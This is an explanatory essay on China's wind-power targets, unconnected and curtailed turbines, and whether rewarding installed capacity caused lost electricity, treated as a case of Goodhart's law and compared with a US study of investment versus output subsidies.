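# China's wind-capacity targets and idle turbines as an example of Goodhart's law

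## What did China's wind targets measure, and who was rewarded for what?

In the 2000s and 2010s China built more wind-power capacity than any other country. Its installed total rose from about 1.3 gigawatts (GW) in 2005 to 168.7 GW in 2016, more than the European Union had. Many of these turbines delivered less electricity than they could have. At the end of 2010 about a third of the capacity was not connected to the grid, and in 2016 the north-western province of Gansu lost 43% of its potential wind output because the grid did not take the power.

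The episode can serve as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The measure is a proxy, a quantity that officials can count and that stands in for their goal. In the usual account of the Chinese case, the proxy is wind capacity and the goal is clean electricity. Whether that account is right depends a good deal on what the planners wrote down and what each party stood to gain.

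### Capacity and electricity

Installed capacity is the maximum power that all erected turbines could produce, whether or not they are connected to the grid. Grid-connected capacity counts only the turbines that are connected and can deliver electricity. Both describe equipment and are measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Generation is the electricity delivered over a period, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (1 TWh is 1,000 GWh). A 1 GW wind farm running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would deliver 8.76 TWh, but no wind farm reaches this because the wind varies. The capacity factor is actual generation divided by what the same capacity would produce at full power all year.

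A turbine's potential output can be lost before or after it is connected to the grid. Connection delay is the time between erecting a turbine and connecting it. Curtailment is electricity that connected turbines could have produced but did not, because the grid operator would not take it. The curtailment rate is curtailed electricity divided by the sum of curtailed and delivered electricity. Gansu's 43% is therefore a share of potential output (10.4 of 24.0 TWh), not the share of turbines that stood idle.

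China's wind capacity factor for 2016 depends on whether the calculation includes turbines not connected to the grid. Chinese wind farms delivered 241 TWh that year. Huenteler, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Why is China's wind power generation not living up to its potential?*, compare this with the 168.7 GW installed. At full power that fleet would have produced about 1,478 TWh, so the capacity factor is 16.3% (they print 16.5%). The official statistics, translated in China Energy Portal's *2016 wind power installations and production by province*, count only the 148.64 GW connected to the grid, which leaves out about 20 GW of turbines. Full-power output is then about 1,302 TWh and the capacity factor 18.5%.

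The official statistics also give 1,742 "full-load hours", the time at full power that would have yielded the year's output, or 19.9% of the year. The statisticians seem to have divided output by something like the average connected capacity during the year, because 241 TWh over 1,742 hours implies about 138 GW, roughly midway between the totals at the start and end of 2016. Dividing by year-end capacity would give a lower figure in a fast-growing fleet, because turbines that start up late in the year have little time to generate. Huenteler and colleagues found that correcting for start dates raised China's average capacity factor for 2006–2013 from 14.4% to 18.2%.

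So a low capacity factor does not by itself measure waste. Some of the 2016 shortfall was curtailment. Adding back the 49.7 TWh that the grid did not take would raise China's capacity factor from 18.5% to 22.3%. But China also compares badly when year-end installed capacity is the denominator for every country. On that basis, Huenteler and colleagues put the European Union at 22.5% and the United States at 32.0%.

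### What the 2007 plan targeted

The main text is the *Medium and Long-Term Development Plan for Renewable Energy in China*, which the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top economic planning body, issued in September 2007. Its broadest aim was to raise renewable energy to 10% of primary energy consumption by 2010 and 15% by 2020. Under that aim, the commission set three targets relevant to wind, each in a different unit.

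| Target | Unit | Applies to | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind capacity | Grid-connected capacity | The whole country | 5 GW | 30 GW |
| Non-hydro renewable share | Generation | Areas with large power grids | 1% | Over 3% |
| Capacity quota | Company's own installed capacity | Generators owning over 5 GW | 3% | Over 8% |

China's national capacity targets were for grid-connected capacity rather than turbines built. The plan's English draft has "installed grid-connected wind capacity" for both years, so a turbine without a connection would not count. *Renewable Energy Development Targets*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy listings, also describes a later goal of 10 GW as "on-grid" capacity. There was also a target for electricity itself, since the commission wrote the 1% and 3% shares as shares of "power generation". Wang, Kitson and colleagues (2016), in *Wind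 Power in China*, a critical study from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, therefore overstate the case when they write that the government "has always targeted capacity as opposed to generation", perhaps because they restate those shares as shares of capacity.

However, the generation target was weak in two ways. The commission required large generating companies to meet the capacity quota, but it set the generation share for areas, without naming any company that had to reach it. The target was also low. According to the government's renewable-energy plan for 2011–2015, *可再生能源发展“十二五”规划*, wind farms generated 50 TWh in 2010, and hydropower generated 686.7 TWh, or 16.2% of the national total. This implies a total of about 4,240 TWh, of which wind alone made up roughly 1.2%. China could therefore reach its 1% target in 2010, when a third of its turbines were not connected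 to the grid.

The commission introduced the wind targets not only to get more electricity but also to use large-scale wind farms to speed up "wind energy technology improvement and industrial development". By 2010 China was to make most of its main renewable equipment at home, and by 2020 to do so largely with its own intellectual property. Capacity is a fairly good measure of progress towards that industrial goal, because every turbine erected is a sale for a manufacturer whether or not it ever turns. The industrial policy also achieved its aim of expanding domestic manufacturing. Officials favoured projects with a high share of Chinese-made parts, and by Wang and colleagues' figures domestic manufacturers went from 25% of the home market in 2004 to 87% in 2009. Whether capacity was a failed proxy therefore depends on whether it is judged against electricity generation or industrial development.

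China met its early wind targets years ahead of schedule. China Daily's *Wind power generation grows 95%* (2008) reported that installed capacity had reached 6.05 GW by the end of 2007, meeting the 2010 goal three years early. In March 2008 the government doubled the 2010 target to 10 GW. Ni (2008), in *China's Wind-Power Generation Policy and Market Developments*, concluded that officials raised the target because existing policies and projects would bring capacity to at least 10 GW anyway. In ENN's *China's Wind Power Development Exceeds Expectations*, Li Junfeng, the head of a Chinese renewables trade association, and two co-authors called the new goal still too modest and expected 20 GW by 2010. UPI (2009) reported in January 2009 that completed projects had passed 10 GW, about two years early. Dialogue Earth's *An unlikely boost for Chinese wind* gives 25.8 GW for the end of that year,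 already above the 20 GW expected for 2010.

These announcements counted installed capacity, but the plan's targets were for connected capacity, which probably changes one of the dates. If more than about 17% of the 6.05 GW lacked a connection at the end of 2007, China had not yet reached 5 GW of connected capacity. Wang and colleagues put the unconnected share at around 18% in 2006 and 35% in 2010, so China more likely met the first target in 2008, two years early. It had met the 10 GW target by the end of 2009 even if 35% of the turbines then standing had no connection. *可再生能源发展“十二五”规划* gives 31 GW of connected capacity at the end of 2010, so China clearly met the 2020 target ten years early.

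China's national wind targets mostly rose after construction did. The target for 2020 went from 30 GW to 100 GW in 2008 and to 150 GW in early 2010. Because builders passed targets years early, the wish to reach them can't explain the pace of construction. The companies and governments that did the building had other reasons to build so quickly.

### Who gained from what

The capacity quota gave large power companies a reason to own turbines. A company with 50 GW of plant, most of it coal, would need 1.5 GW of non-hydro renewables by 2010. If it met the quota with wind, those turbines would deliver about 2.6 TWh a year at a capacity factor of 20% and 3.9 TWh at 30%, but the company would get the same credit either way. Ni at one point describes the quota as a share of generation, but the commission's text specifies installed capacity, and Wang and colleagues also stress that the quota did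 not count actual production.

Before 2009, the companies accepted low profits on wind farms, which suggests that they wanted something besides the income from electricity and took the quota seriously. The government awarded large sites by tender in those years, and developers bid the price per kilowatt-hour at which they would sell electricity. Ni found that the big state-owned generators deliberately bid low, giving up profit to secure wind resources before the obligation they expected. Their profits from coal and hydropower let them do this, but smaller private firms could not match them. For the Huitengliang wind farm in Inner Mongolia in 2006, the winning bid was about 0.406 yuan and the highest was 0.565. Even in 2007, after the government gave price less weight in scoring bids, winners could cover their costs but fell short of a return of 8–10%.

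Davidson, Kahrl and Karplus (2016) write in *Towards a political economy framework for wind power* that, in many cases, state-owned developers had cheap finance and were rewarded mainly for the capacity they built. This is a judgement by informed observers, not a measurement, but it fits the bidding record. State-owned enterprises made up 90% of China's wind developers at the end of 2008.

The feed-in tariff, by contrast, rewarded generation directly, so Chinese policy did not pay only for turbines. In 2009 the government replaced the tenders with a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour delivered to the grid. Huenteler and colleagues give the range as 0.49 to 0.61 yuan, with lower prices in windier regions. Unconnected turbines and curtailed electricity earn nothing under such a scheme. A 50 MW farm with a capacity factor of 25% delivers about 110 GWh a year, worth about 55 million yuan at 0.50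 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and a curtailment rate of 20% would cost it 11 million yuan a year.

However, the tariff came only after installed capacity had passed both versions of the 2010 target. Its fixed price per kilowatt-hour also encouraged developers to build wherever they expected profitable output, without indicating whether the local grid had room. Wang and colleagues argue that the tariff drew more development to the windy north than the grid there could accommodate. A developer who expected the grid to catch up could respond to a payment for electricity by building more turbines than the grid could use.

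Provincial and local governments had little direct stake in how much electricity wind farms produced. In Davidson and colleagues' account, officials wanted capacity because building it counted as investment, raised gross domestic product, and brought jobs and orders for a favoured industry. Some cities competed for wind farms by offering land. The competition was easy because provinces could approve projects below 50 MW themselves, while larger ones went to the NDRC in Beijing. Developers responded with many farms of exactly 49.5 MW, the capacity of 33 turbines of 1.5 MW or 66 of 750 kW, both common sizes at the time. One more turbine of either size would have taken a farm over the limit.

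Davidson and colleagues describe this as a search for the faster route to construction and do not say how many farms were involved. Wang and colleagues note that small projects escaped the stricter feasibility reviews, including the review of grid access. The split in approval lasted until 2011. Grid companies were even more reluctant to connect farms of this size, especially remote ones that needed long new lines. Of all the behaviour in the episode, keeping projects small looks most like gaming a number, but that number was an administrative threshold with no direct link to the national wind targets.

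That left the grid companies with duties and little to gain. The Renewable Energy Law, in force from January 2006, required them to connect renewable generators and buy their power, and the 2007 plan made them responsible for building the transmission lines. Electricity consumers paid the extra cost of the power through a surcharge on their bills. Ni reports that grid companies received a supplement for the lines of 0.01 yuan per kilowatt-hour for distances up to 50 kilometres, rising to 0.03 yuan beyond 100. A 49.5 MW farm in the most distant band that delivered 100 GWh a year would bring in 3 million yuan a year. Because the supplement depended on electricity delivered, a grid company that built a line to a poor site carried part of the risk. The rules provided no payment for balancing the grid against a variable supply. A 2009 amendment to the law introduced fines of up to double the economic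 loss for grid companies that failed to buy the power, but according to Wang and colleagues, the electricity regulator was reluctant to enforce penalties.

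## Why did turbines stand unconnected or switched off, and what changed?

Unconnected turbines were most common around 2010. By 2016 most turbines were connected to the grid, and curtailment in the windiest provinces had become the bigger problem.

### Missing connections

*China's wind electricity and cost of carbon mitigation are more expensive than anticipated* (Lam, Branstetter and Azevedo, 2016) compares industry counts of erected turbines with official counts of connected ones. Between 25% and 31% of installed capacity was unconnected in 2006–2008, and the share peaked at 34% in 2010. The paper describes the 2010 turbines as "never spinning their blades", which is too strong, because a year-end count includes turbines that were erected in the autumn and would be connected in the spring.

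When a fleet grows this fast, even a modest connection delay leaves a large share of it unconnected. Lam and colleagues say that installed capacity doubled every year between 2006 and 2010. At that rate, if every turbine waits *d* years to be connected, the capacity connected today equals the capacity installed *d* years ago, which is 2^(−*d*) of today's total. The unconnected share is therefore 1 − 2^(−*d*), or 34% for a delay of 0.6 years (about seven months).

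Doubling is a slight exaggeration for 2010 itself. If the 31 GW of connected capacity was 66% of the total, about 47 GW stood at the end of that year, against 25.8 GW a year earlier. That is growth of roughly 80%, and it takes a delay of a little over eight months to produce the same 34%. The same arithmetic gives these unconnected shares for other combinations:

| Yearly growth of the fleet | 3-month delay | 7-month delay | 12-month delay |
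|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 14% | 29% | 44% |
| 15% | 3% | 8% | 13% |

A wait of seven or eight months is not absurd for a remote wind farm that needs a new power line. The well-known figure of a third unconnected is therefore due at least as much to fast construction as to slow grid companies.

This also means the unconnected share could fall without the wait for a connection getting shorter. Huenteler and colleagues estimate that delays were much shorter than seven months in 2006 and rose to more than a year by 2013. Their 2006 estimate fits Wang and colleagues' unconnected share of about 18% better than Lam and colleagues' 25% or more, since 18% implies a delay of three or four months. At the end of 2016, about 12% of installed capacity was unconnected. But connected capacity grew by only 15% that year, and at that rate a 12% share corresponds to a delay of about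 eleven months. The unconnected share had fallen by almost two thirds since 2010, while the typical wait had probably grown.

The delays arose mainly because developers could build a wind farm faster than grid companies could plan and build a line to it, and because provinces could approve farms below 50 MW with little review of grid access. Lam and colleagues note that unconnected turbines are uncommon in the United States, where planners often consider the grid before construction starts.

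Grid companies also had technical reasons to be wary. In February 2011 an equipment fault at a Gansu substation set off a chain of failures that disconnected 598 turbines with a combined capacity of more than 800 MW. Other power plants have to make up such a loss almost at once. Lam and colleagues cite counts of 80 similar accidents in 2010 and 193 in 2011, of which 54 each took more than 500 MW off the grid.

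By 2015 the highest unconnected shares were in Qinghai (47%), Guangxi (42%), Sichuan (37%) and Hunan (37%), rather than in the main wind provinces. Officials had steered new projects towards such provinces as curtailment worsened elsewhere, and a small, fast-growing fleet will have many turbines waiting for connection at any one time. A province could do badly on connections and well on curtailment, or the reverse. Qinghai, for example, had no wind curtailment in 2016.

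### Curtailment in Gansu

In 2008 the central government approved a wind base at Jiuquan, in the desert in western Gansu, as the first of several planned bases of around 10 GW or more. After the turbines were built, Gansu's curtailment rate rose from around 20% in 2013 to 39% in 2015 and 43% in 2016, when the grid took 13.8 TWh of wind power and 10.4 TWh was curtailed, according to China Energy Portal's *2016 Northwest wind and PV output and curtailment statistics*.

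When a grid can't take all the available power, its operator typically tells many wind farms to reduce their output for some hours. A turbine in Gansu might therefore run freely one day and at half power the next, so losing 43% of output did not mean that particular turbines stood idle all year. The province's 12.8 GW of connected turbines had a capacity factor of 12%, compared with the roughly 22% they would have had without curtailment.

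China curtailed 49.7 TWh of wind power in 2016, a rate of 17%. Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Gansu accounted for almost three quarters of the lost electricity.

### Why the grid turned wind power away

The best wind sites were far from the cities and factories of the east and south. In 2016 Gansu had 19.6 GW of wind and solar capacity, while its electricity demand peaked at 13.4 GW. This gap overstates the problem, because turbines and solar panels rarely all run at full power together. Gansu could have produced an average of about 3.7 GW of wind and solar power that year, including what was curtailed. The province could have used a good deal more of it if other power plants had reduced their output when the wind blew, or if it could have sent more of the surplus elsewhere.

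Sending the power elsewhere required long-distance lines, which came late. The direct-current line from Jiuquan to Hunan, about 2,400 kilometres long, began operating only in 2017, nine years after the wind base was approved. Officials in the north-west also reported weak points within the provincial grids that could keep power from reaching the long-distance lines.

Using more wind power locally meant running coal plants less, which the rules discouraged. Under what Lam and colleagues call an "equal shares" system, coal plants received contracts at fixed prices, and planners divided operating hours evenly among them. Wind has no fuel cost, so an operator trying to minimise costs would use it first and burn coal for the rest. But doing this on every windy day would leave coal plants short of their hours. The policy therefore left less room for wind power, though Lam and colleagues go too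 far in writing that it "effectively shuts out renewable energy", since wind farms still delivered 241 TWh in 2016.

Some coal plants could not shut down to make room for wind. In northern cities, many plants supply heat to buildings as well as electricity, so they must keep generating through the winter. Winter nights are often windy, but people use little electricity while they sleep. Suppose a hypothetical province needs 8 GW at night and can export another 0.5 GW. Its heating plants must generate 5 GW, and other coal plants stay on at 1.5 GW because they could not restart in time for the morning. That leaves room for 2 GW of wind. If the wind farms could produce 4 GW, the operator has to curtail half of it, even though wind capacity is well below total demand.

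More trade between provinces would have helped in this example, but there was no mature market for it. Lam and colleagues list several obstacles, including unclear authority over transmission, tariffs that differed by region, and grid companies' conflicts of interest. Provinces that might have imported wind power usually had their own coal plants, which paid local taxes and employed local people, so officials had little reason to buy it.

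In 2015, China's electricity consumption rose by only about half a percent, while coal and other thermal capacity grew by 8%, hydropower capacity by 6% and wind capacity by 36%. Inner Mongolia had already built more than it needed. Lam and colleagues estimate that its new thermal plants from 2011 to 2014 could by themselves have produced 73 TWh a year, about 18 TWh more than the growth in local consumption. New wind farms there were competing with new coal plants for too little demand.

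Dong and colleagues (2018) found that China had two waves of curtailment with different causes. National rates calculated from Lam and colleagues' data also show two peaks. The rate rose from 9% in 2010 to 14% in 2011 and 17% in 2012, fell to 8% in 2014, then climbed to about 15% in 2015 and 17% in 2016. Slow demand growth fits the second rise well but can't explain the first, when China's electricity use was still growing quickly. Inflexible coal plants and delays in building transmission lines are more plausible causes of the first wave, and both persisted into the second.

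### What the government changed

In March 2016 the National Energy Administration (NEA), the government's energy regulator, stopped approving ordinary new wind projects in six regions with severe curtailment: Inner Mongolia, Jilin, Heilongjiang, Gansu, Ningxia and Xinjiang. Developers could still finish projects that already had approval, although Lam and colleagues describe the measure as a halt to construction. According to provincial figures from China Energy Portal, the six regions connected 4.8 GW of wind in 2016, a quarter of the national total, but Gansu added only 0.25 GW.

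Later that year, the NEA turned the halt into an annual warning system. It graded each province red, orange or green, largely on how much wind power the province was wasting, and a red grade blocked new projects. A province that wanted more turbines now had to reduce its curtailment first, which gave local officials who cared about investment a reason to care about how much electricity was delivered.

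The government also told grid companies to buy a minimum number of full-load hours from each wind farm in regions with curtailment. Gansu's minimum was 1,800 hours a year, but its farms at first fell far short, averaging 1,088 in 2016.

The national wind plans for 2011–2015 and 2016–2020 both set targets for connected capacity and generation. In the first plan, the targets were 100 GW and 190 TWh. By 2015 China had about 129 GW of connected capacity, 29% above the target, but generated only about 186 TWh, slightly below the target. The targets for 2020 were 210 GW and 420 TWh, which together imply 2,000 full-load hours, or a capacity factor of about 23%. China exceeded both, with about 282 GW and 467 TWh. Capacity exceeded its target by more (34%) than generation did (11%), partly because developers connected many turbines just before subsidies ended that December.

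The official curtailment rate fell to 12% in 2017, 7% in 2018 and 4% in 2019, and stayed around 3% for the next few years. The fall can't be credited specifically to the warning system or the new generation target, because the halt, the warnings, the purchase guarantee and the target all arrived within a year. Over the same period, new long-distance lines also opened, developers moved to the south and east, and electricity demand began to grow strongly again.

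Comparing provinces does not isolate the effect of the NEA's restrictions either. The NEA restricted the regions with the worst curtailment, which also had the most to gain from new transmission lines and recovering demand. Curtailment would therefore be expected to fall faster in the red provinces even if the red grade had no effect. The grade probably helped by slowing construction in the places least able to absorb more wind power, but the national rate does not show how much of the improvement it caused.

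### Curtailment since 2024

Curtailment has since risen again. According to The Japan Times (2025), the official wind curtailment rate was 3.9% in the first half of 2024 and 6.6% in the first half of 2025. Howe and Varadhan (2026) reported for Reuters that it was 9.1% in the first half of 2026. China Daily's *Integration of coal, new energy steers green push* (2026) gives the equivalent utilization rate, meaning that the grid accepted 90.9% of potential output. The early months of the year are often windy, so the rate for the whole of 2026 may be lower. The 9.1% rate is still far below Gansu's 43%, but it applies to a much larger fleet. China had 710 GW of wind capacity at the end of October 2026, according to NEA statistics reported in 东方财富网's *前10月全国风电装机容量同比增20.0% 透露出啥信号* (2026). That is nearly five times the connected capacity of 2016.

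The true curtailment rate may be well above the official one. Global Energy Monitor's *China wasted enough wind and solar to cover all new power demand* (2026), written with the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, puts curtailed wind and solar at 360 TWh for the first half of 2026, up 49% from a year earlier. Howe and Varadhan give this as 26.1% of potential output, against official rates of 9.1% for wind and 8.6% for solar. The two research groups used weather data to estimate how much the turbines and panels could have produced, so their figure includes unreported curtailment, but any overestimate of potential output would also count as waste. Their estimate also combines wind and solar, so it does not give a rate for wind alone. The official figures leave out unreported curtailment, and in March 2026 the NEA stopped publishing monthly rates by province.

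In 2024 officials decided to accept more curtailment. They lowered the minimum utilization rate for regions rich in wind and sun from 95% to 90%, which raised the permitted curtailment rate from 5% to 10%. Energy Connects' *China's Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise* (2026) links this to the record installations of 2024 and 2025. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a region can waste a larger share of its power and still deliver more. A region that could produce 10 TWh and loses 5% delivers 9.5 TWh. If it builds enough to produce 15 TWh and loses 10%, it delivers 13.5 TWh. Building enough lines to carry all the power would cost more than the extra electricity is worth. But the old limit had also restrained building where the grid was full, and the government loosened it when developers reached it.

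Some of the old causes remain despite extensive work to fix them. Xinhua's *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (2026) counts 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines in operation. Owners modified 485 GW of coal plant between 2021 and 2025 so that it could vary its output more, according to China Daily. Yet Gansu is again among the regions with the highest curtailment. Coal plants also still have a protected share of demand. Global Energy Monitor reports that the government expects them to sign annual contracts for 60–70% of the electricity they delivered the year before. Developers opened 30 GW of new coal plant in the first half of 2026 and retired 2.7 GW. Carbon Brief (2026) attributes the growth in power-sector emissions in early 2026 to the rise in unused wind and solar power.

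Under a 2025 pricing reform, wind and solar farms that start up from June of that year no longer get a guaranteed fixed price for their electricity. They sell it on the market, and provincial auctions offer price support for part of their output. Market prices tend to fall when a region has more wind power than it can use, so developers now have a stronger reason to avoid crowded sites. Howe and Varadhan report that the reform and rising curtailment contributed to a 66% drop in new solar installations in 2026. Wind has held up better, and its capacity was still growing at 20% a year in October.

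The government's main long-term goal is again for capacity. In September 2025 it pledged to reach 3,600 GW of wind and solar together by 2035, though the same pledge includes a goal to get more than 30% of the energy China uses from non-fossil sources. Global Times' *China's wind and solar power capacity tops 2 billion kW* (2026) gives 2,010 GW for the end of September 2026. Reaching 3,600 GW would take about 170 GW a year, and China added around 300 GW in the preceding twelve months. As in 2008, developers are already building faster than the target requires.

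Wind companies declared a goal of 1,300 GW of wind alone by 2030 at a conference in Beijing in October 2025. This goal often appears beside the government's less demanding one. Meeting it would mean adding about 140 GW of wind a year from now on, compared with roughly 118 GW in the year to October 2026.

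## Did rewarding capacity cause the lost electricity?

The case for blaming capacity rewards is that the quota took no account of output. Windy sites, efficient turbines and prompt grid connections all cost money or time, and none earned extra credit. A company that mainly wanted the credit would therefore buy cheap turbines, put them wherever land was easy to get and leave the grid connection for later. *Wind power generation in China* (Yang, Patiño-Echeverri and Yang, 2012) lists the lack of a generation quota among the main reasons why output lagged behind capacity, along with the weak grid and the lack of incentives to provide transmission and backup power. *China's Wind Power Development* (Zhang and colleagues, 2013) also calls the preference for capacity targets over generation targets a policy failure.

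The way developers assessed sites gives some support to the idea that rewarding capacity led to lost electricity. An investor relying on income from a wind farm's electricity for 20 years would normally want to know how windy the site was. Huenteler and colleagues report that few developers measured the wind at a site for several years before building, and that many relied on short measurements or on data from nearby weather stations. Provincial governments and state-owned banks did not regularly ask for more, whereas banks in Europe and the United States commonly require a detailed assessment before they lend.

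### Three objections

Wind farms earned nearly all their money by delivering electricity, under both the feed-in tariff and the earlier tenders. Many also sold carbon credits through the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme under which rich countries paid for emission cuts in poorer ones, and the number of credits depended on output too. *The China wind paradox* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2019) mentions one direct payment for capacity, 300 yuan per kilowatt between 2006 and 2011, but it was worth only about 3–5% of the cost of building a wind farm.

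The national targets also fit the claim poorly, because they counted grid-connected capacity and builders exceeded them too early for the targets to have determined the pace of construction.

These objections are good, but each refutes only part of the claim. A curtailed turbine still counted in full towards a target for connected capacity, so the point about connection applies better to the unconnected turbines of 2010 than to the curtailment of 2016. Companies still had to meet their own rising quotas even when China beat its national targets. A company that grew from 50 GW to 100 GW of plant between 2010 and 2020 would have seen its quota for non-hydro renewables rise from 1.5 GW to 8 GW. Local officials who wanted investment also had no reason to stop at a national target. Paying for electricity discourages waste only up to a point, because a developer who can lose a tenth of a farm's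 output and still make a profit will probably go on building.

### What the companies were competing for

Zhu and colleagues investigated why companies kept building in provinces where grid operators were already refusing their power. Between May 2016 and July 2017, they held 38 interviews with 50 people. About half worked for seven large state-owned power companies, and most of the rest were officials, grid managers, bankers and private developers.

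The interviewees said Beijing did not order any company to build wind farms. Officials assembled each year's national plan largely from the projects provinces reported, and companies treated the five-year targets as guidance. Company headquarters normally approved a project only if its expected return was at least 8–10%, and one company stopped investing in the north because of curtailment.

The main reason companies gave for entering the wind business was an expected quota on the electricity they generated, with limits on coal power for those that fell short. The government had not adopted that rule. Its 2007 quota was on capacity, and people looking back a decade later may have confused the two. If companies did expect a quota on generation, they had a reason to care about output, and the claim that they needed only turbines is weaker.

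Later the companies competed mainly for sites. A good site in the north could attract a dozen developers, and most companies believed the government would eventually fix curtailment. They tried to secure land and wait, but they risked losing a site if they didn't start construction within two years of approval. Local governments with annual investment targets pressed them to finish quickly. Developers also hurried because the central government cut the feed-in tariff for farms that started up after the end of 2015. So a company might knowingly build a farm that would lose money for several years. In Guazhou, a county in Gansu, a typical farm needed about 1,800 full-load hours a year to break even. Farms there averaged 1,859 hours in 2013 and 992 in 2016.

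The required return did not reliably screen out bad projects, because developers supplied the forecasts used to calculate it. Zhu and colleagues found that companies often assumed curtailment would stay at past levels, never that it would rise, and that some deliberately underestimated it. A May 2014 feasibility report for a large project in Xinjiang did not discuss curtailment, although the local rate had reached 20% the year before. The projected return was 9%, and the minimum was 8%. Losing 10% of the operating hours would have pushed the return below the minimum, and by 2016 the local curtailment rate was close to 50%.

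Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that the companies were pursuing long-term profit. That seems right but incomplete, though managers have an obvious interest in describing their decisions as commercial, and cheap state finance made the losses easier to bear. The interviews also show that there were rewards for adding capacity. Companies set their branches annual installation targets to keep up with rivals, and local officials needed turbines built to meet their investment targets. These rewards probably help explain why building continued after curtailment became severe, but they came more from competition and local governments than from the national wind targets.

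### Where the output was lost

Huenteler and colleagues have the best data on the separate question of whether companies also neglected sites and turbines. Their data cover 64,272 turbines at 1,065 Chinese sites and 52,959 turbines at 769 American ones, nearly every wind farm built in the two countries by the end of 2013. For each farm, they combined hourly wind speeds with the turbine model, the installation date and the electricity generated.

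The first step was to correct for start dates. This correction matters most in the early years, and it raises the usual capacity factor for 2007 by 90%. It also reverses the trend between 2006 and 2013. The uncorrected figure rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the corrected figure fell from 20.9% to 19.5%.

They then estimated how much more the same capacity could have produced if the grid had connected every turbine at once and taken all its power, if operators had kept downtime to a minimum, and if developers had chosen an efficient turbine on an 80-metre tower at one of the windiest quarter of sites in the same province. They call the result the technical potential. In 2013 Chinese wind farms reached 39.6% of it and American ones 60.7%. The Chinese gap breaks down as follows:

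| Cause of the loss | Capacity factor lost (percentage points) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine model | 9.1 | 31% |
| Siting | 6.9 | 23% |
| Other operating losses | 4.8 | 16% |
| Connection delay | 4.2 | 14% |
| Curtailment | 2.8 | 10% |
| Tower height | 1.7 | 6% |

On these figures, poor project design (turbine model, siting and tower height) accounted for 60% of the gap, and the idle turbines that the popular story blames accounted for only 24%. Design losses also last longer, because a new power line can end a wind farm's curtailment, but a badly placed farm stays where it is for 20 years or more.

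But the ranking depends partly on the order in which the losses are calculated. Huenteler and colleagues seem to have measured the grid losses on the fleet as developers built it, with mediocre turbines on mediocre sites. Connection delay and curtailment reduced the electricity that fleet delivered by about 26%. If an ideal fleet had lost the same 26%, the loss would have been about 13 percentage points instead of 7. Grid losses would then account for 44% of the gap, and the share due to design would fall to roughly 40%. The grid may also explain some of the siting loss, since developers sometimes accepted a less windy site to be near a substation.

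No real wind industry reaches its technical potential, or should try to, because the last improvements cost more than they are worth. The United States is a more realistic standard. It lost more than China to turbine models (10.8 points) but less to siting (4.6 points, 2.3 fewer than China). The biggest differences were in connection delay and curtailment, to which China lost 4.2 and 2.5 points more, respectively. The popular story therefore explains fairly well why China did worse than the United States, though it explains poorly why China fell short of its technical potential.

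American turbines were older on average (5.7 years against 3.6), and older models are less efficient, so the American turbine loss does not show that the two countries chose equally badly. But the timing of China's turbine choices doesn't fit the quota explanation well. From 2008 to 2011, which included the fastest expansion, turbines newly installed in China were more efficient than those newly installed in the United States. China fell behind only in the last years of the data, when the feed-in tariff was already paying for electricity. Huenteler and colleagues point to other influences on turbine choice, such as preferential treatment of domestic manufacturers and personal or corporate ties between developers and suppliers.

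The researchers suggest, based on their analysis and interviews, that the focus on installing turbines may explain the poor design, but they recommend further research on it. Their data also stop before the worst curtailment. The national curtailment rate was about 11% in 2013 and 17% in 2016, so curtailment would probably account for a larger share in a breakdown for 2016.

### A second comparison with the United States

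Lu, McElroy and colleagues (2016) assess Chinese siting more favorably in *Challenges faced by China compared with the US in developing wind power*. They estimated what one standard turbine would produce at different places in both countries. At the sites where wind farms stood in 2012, its average capacity factor would have been 31.9% in China and 34.4% in the United States. Averaged across each whole country, it would have been 22.4% and 28.6%, so Chinese developers had picked places much windier than the country at large.

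American wind farms generated 39.3 TWh more than Chinese ones in 2012, despite having less capacity. Lu and colleagues attribute about 50% of this difference to connection delay, 50% to turbine quality, 49% to curtailment and 18% to weaker wind. These shares add up to more than 100% because China's larger fleet offset losses equal to 68% of the difference.

The two findings on siting are compatible. Lu and colleagues compare Chinese sites with American ones, while Huenteler and colleagues compare each Chinese site with the best sites in its province. A wind farm on the wrong ridge in a windy county would do well in the first comparison and badly in the second. Lu and colleagues would count much of its loss under turbine quality, which also includes poor placement, breakdowns and other operating problems. This may explain why they find Chinese turbines worse than American ones, while Huenteler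 and colleagues find that the choice of turbine model caused a larger loss in the United States.

In both studies, the grid accounts for much of China's disadvantage. Capacity rewards could add to these losses by encouraging companies to build turbines faster than grid companies could connect them, and in places that already had too much power. But inflexible coal plants and late transmission lines would have wasted some wind power whatever the government rewarded.

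### A cleaner test

China and the United States differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of incentives. A better test would compare similar wind farms, some subsidised for being built and others for their output. The United States came close to running this test by accident, and Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney (2022) studied the results in *Investment versus Output Subsidies*.

Until 2009, American wind farms could claim a federal tax credit of about $23 for each megawatt-hour they produced in their first ten years. During the financial crisis, Congress offered the alternative of a cash grant for 30% of the investment cost, regardless of how much electricity the farm produced. Developers could choose between the two for farms that started up from January 2009 to the end of 2012.

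Comparing farms that took the grant with those that did not would be misleading, because developers with less productive farms had more reason to take it. Aldy and colleagues therefore compared all the farms that started up in 2008, which were ineligible for the grant, with all those that started up in 2009. Developers had settled the sites and turbines of both groups before anyone proposed the grant. Based on their wind and turbines, the two groups should have had almost identical capacity factors, 37.5% and 37.2%, but they achieved 34.5% and 31.9%. Only 51 of the 77 farms from 2009 took the grant, so the effect on those farms must have been larger than the raw difference suggests. After also adjusting for size, ownership and other differences, Aldy and colleagues estimate that the grant reduced those farms' capacity factors by 2.9 percentage points, or about 10% of output. A second method,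 which matched similar farms from 2005 to 2012, gives 12%.

Part of the difference probably came from maintenance, since a farm that earns more per megawatt-hour has more reason to repair a broken turbine quickly. The rest came from periods when excess power pushed prices below zero. Farms with the tax credit could pay to stay on the grid and still make money, while farms with the grant had more reason to switch off. Aldy and colleagues estimate that this response to negative prices explains between a third and two thirds of the lost output. They also find that an output subsidy could have bought the same amount of wind power with 29% less public money.

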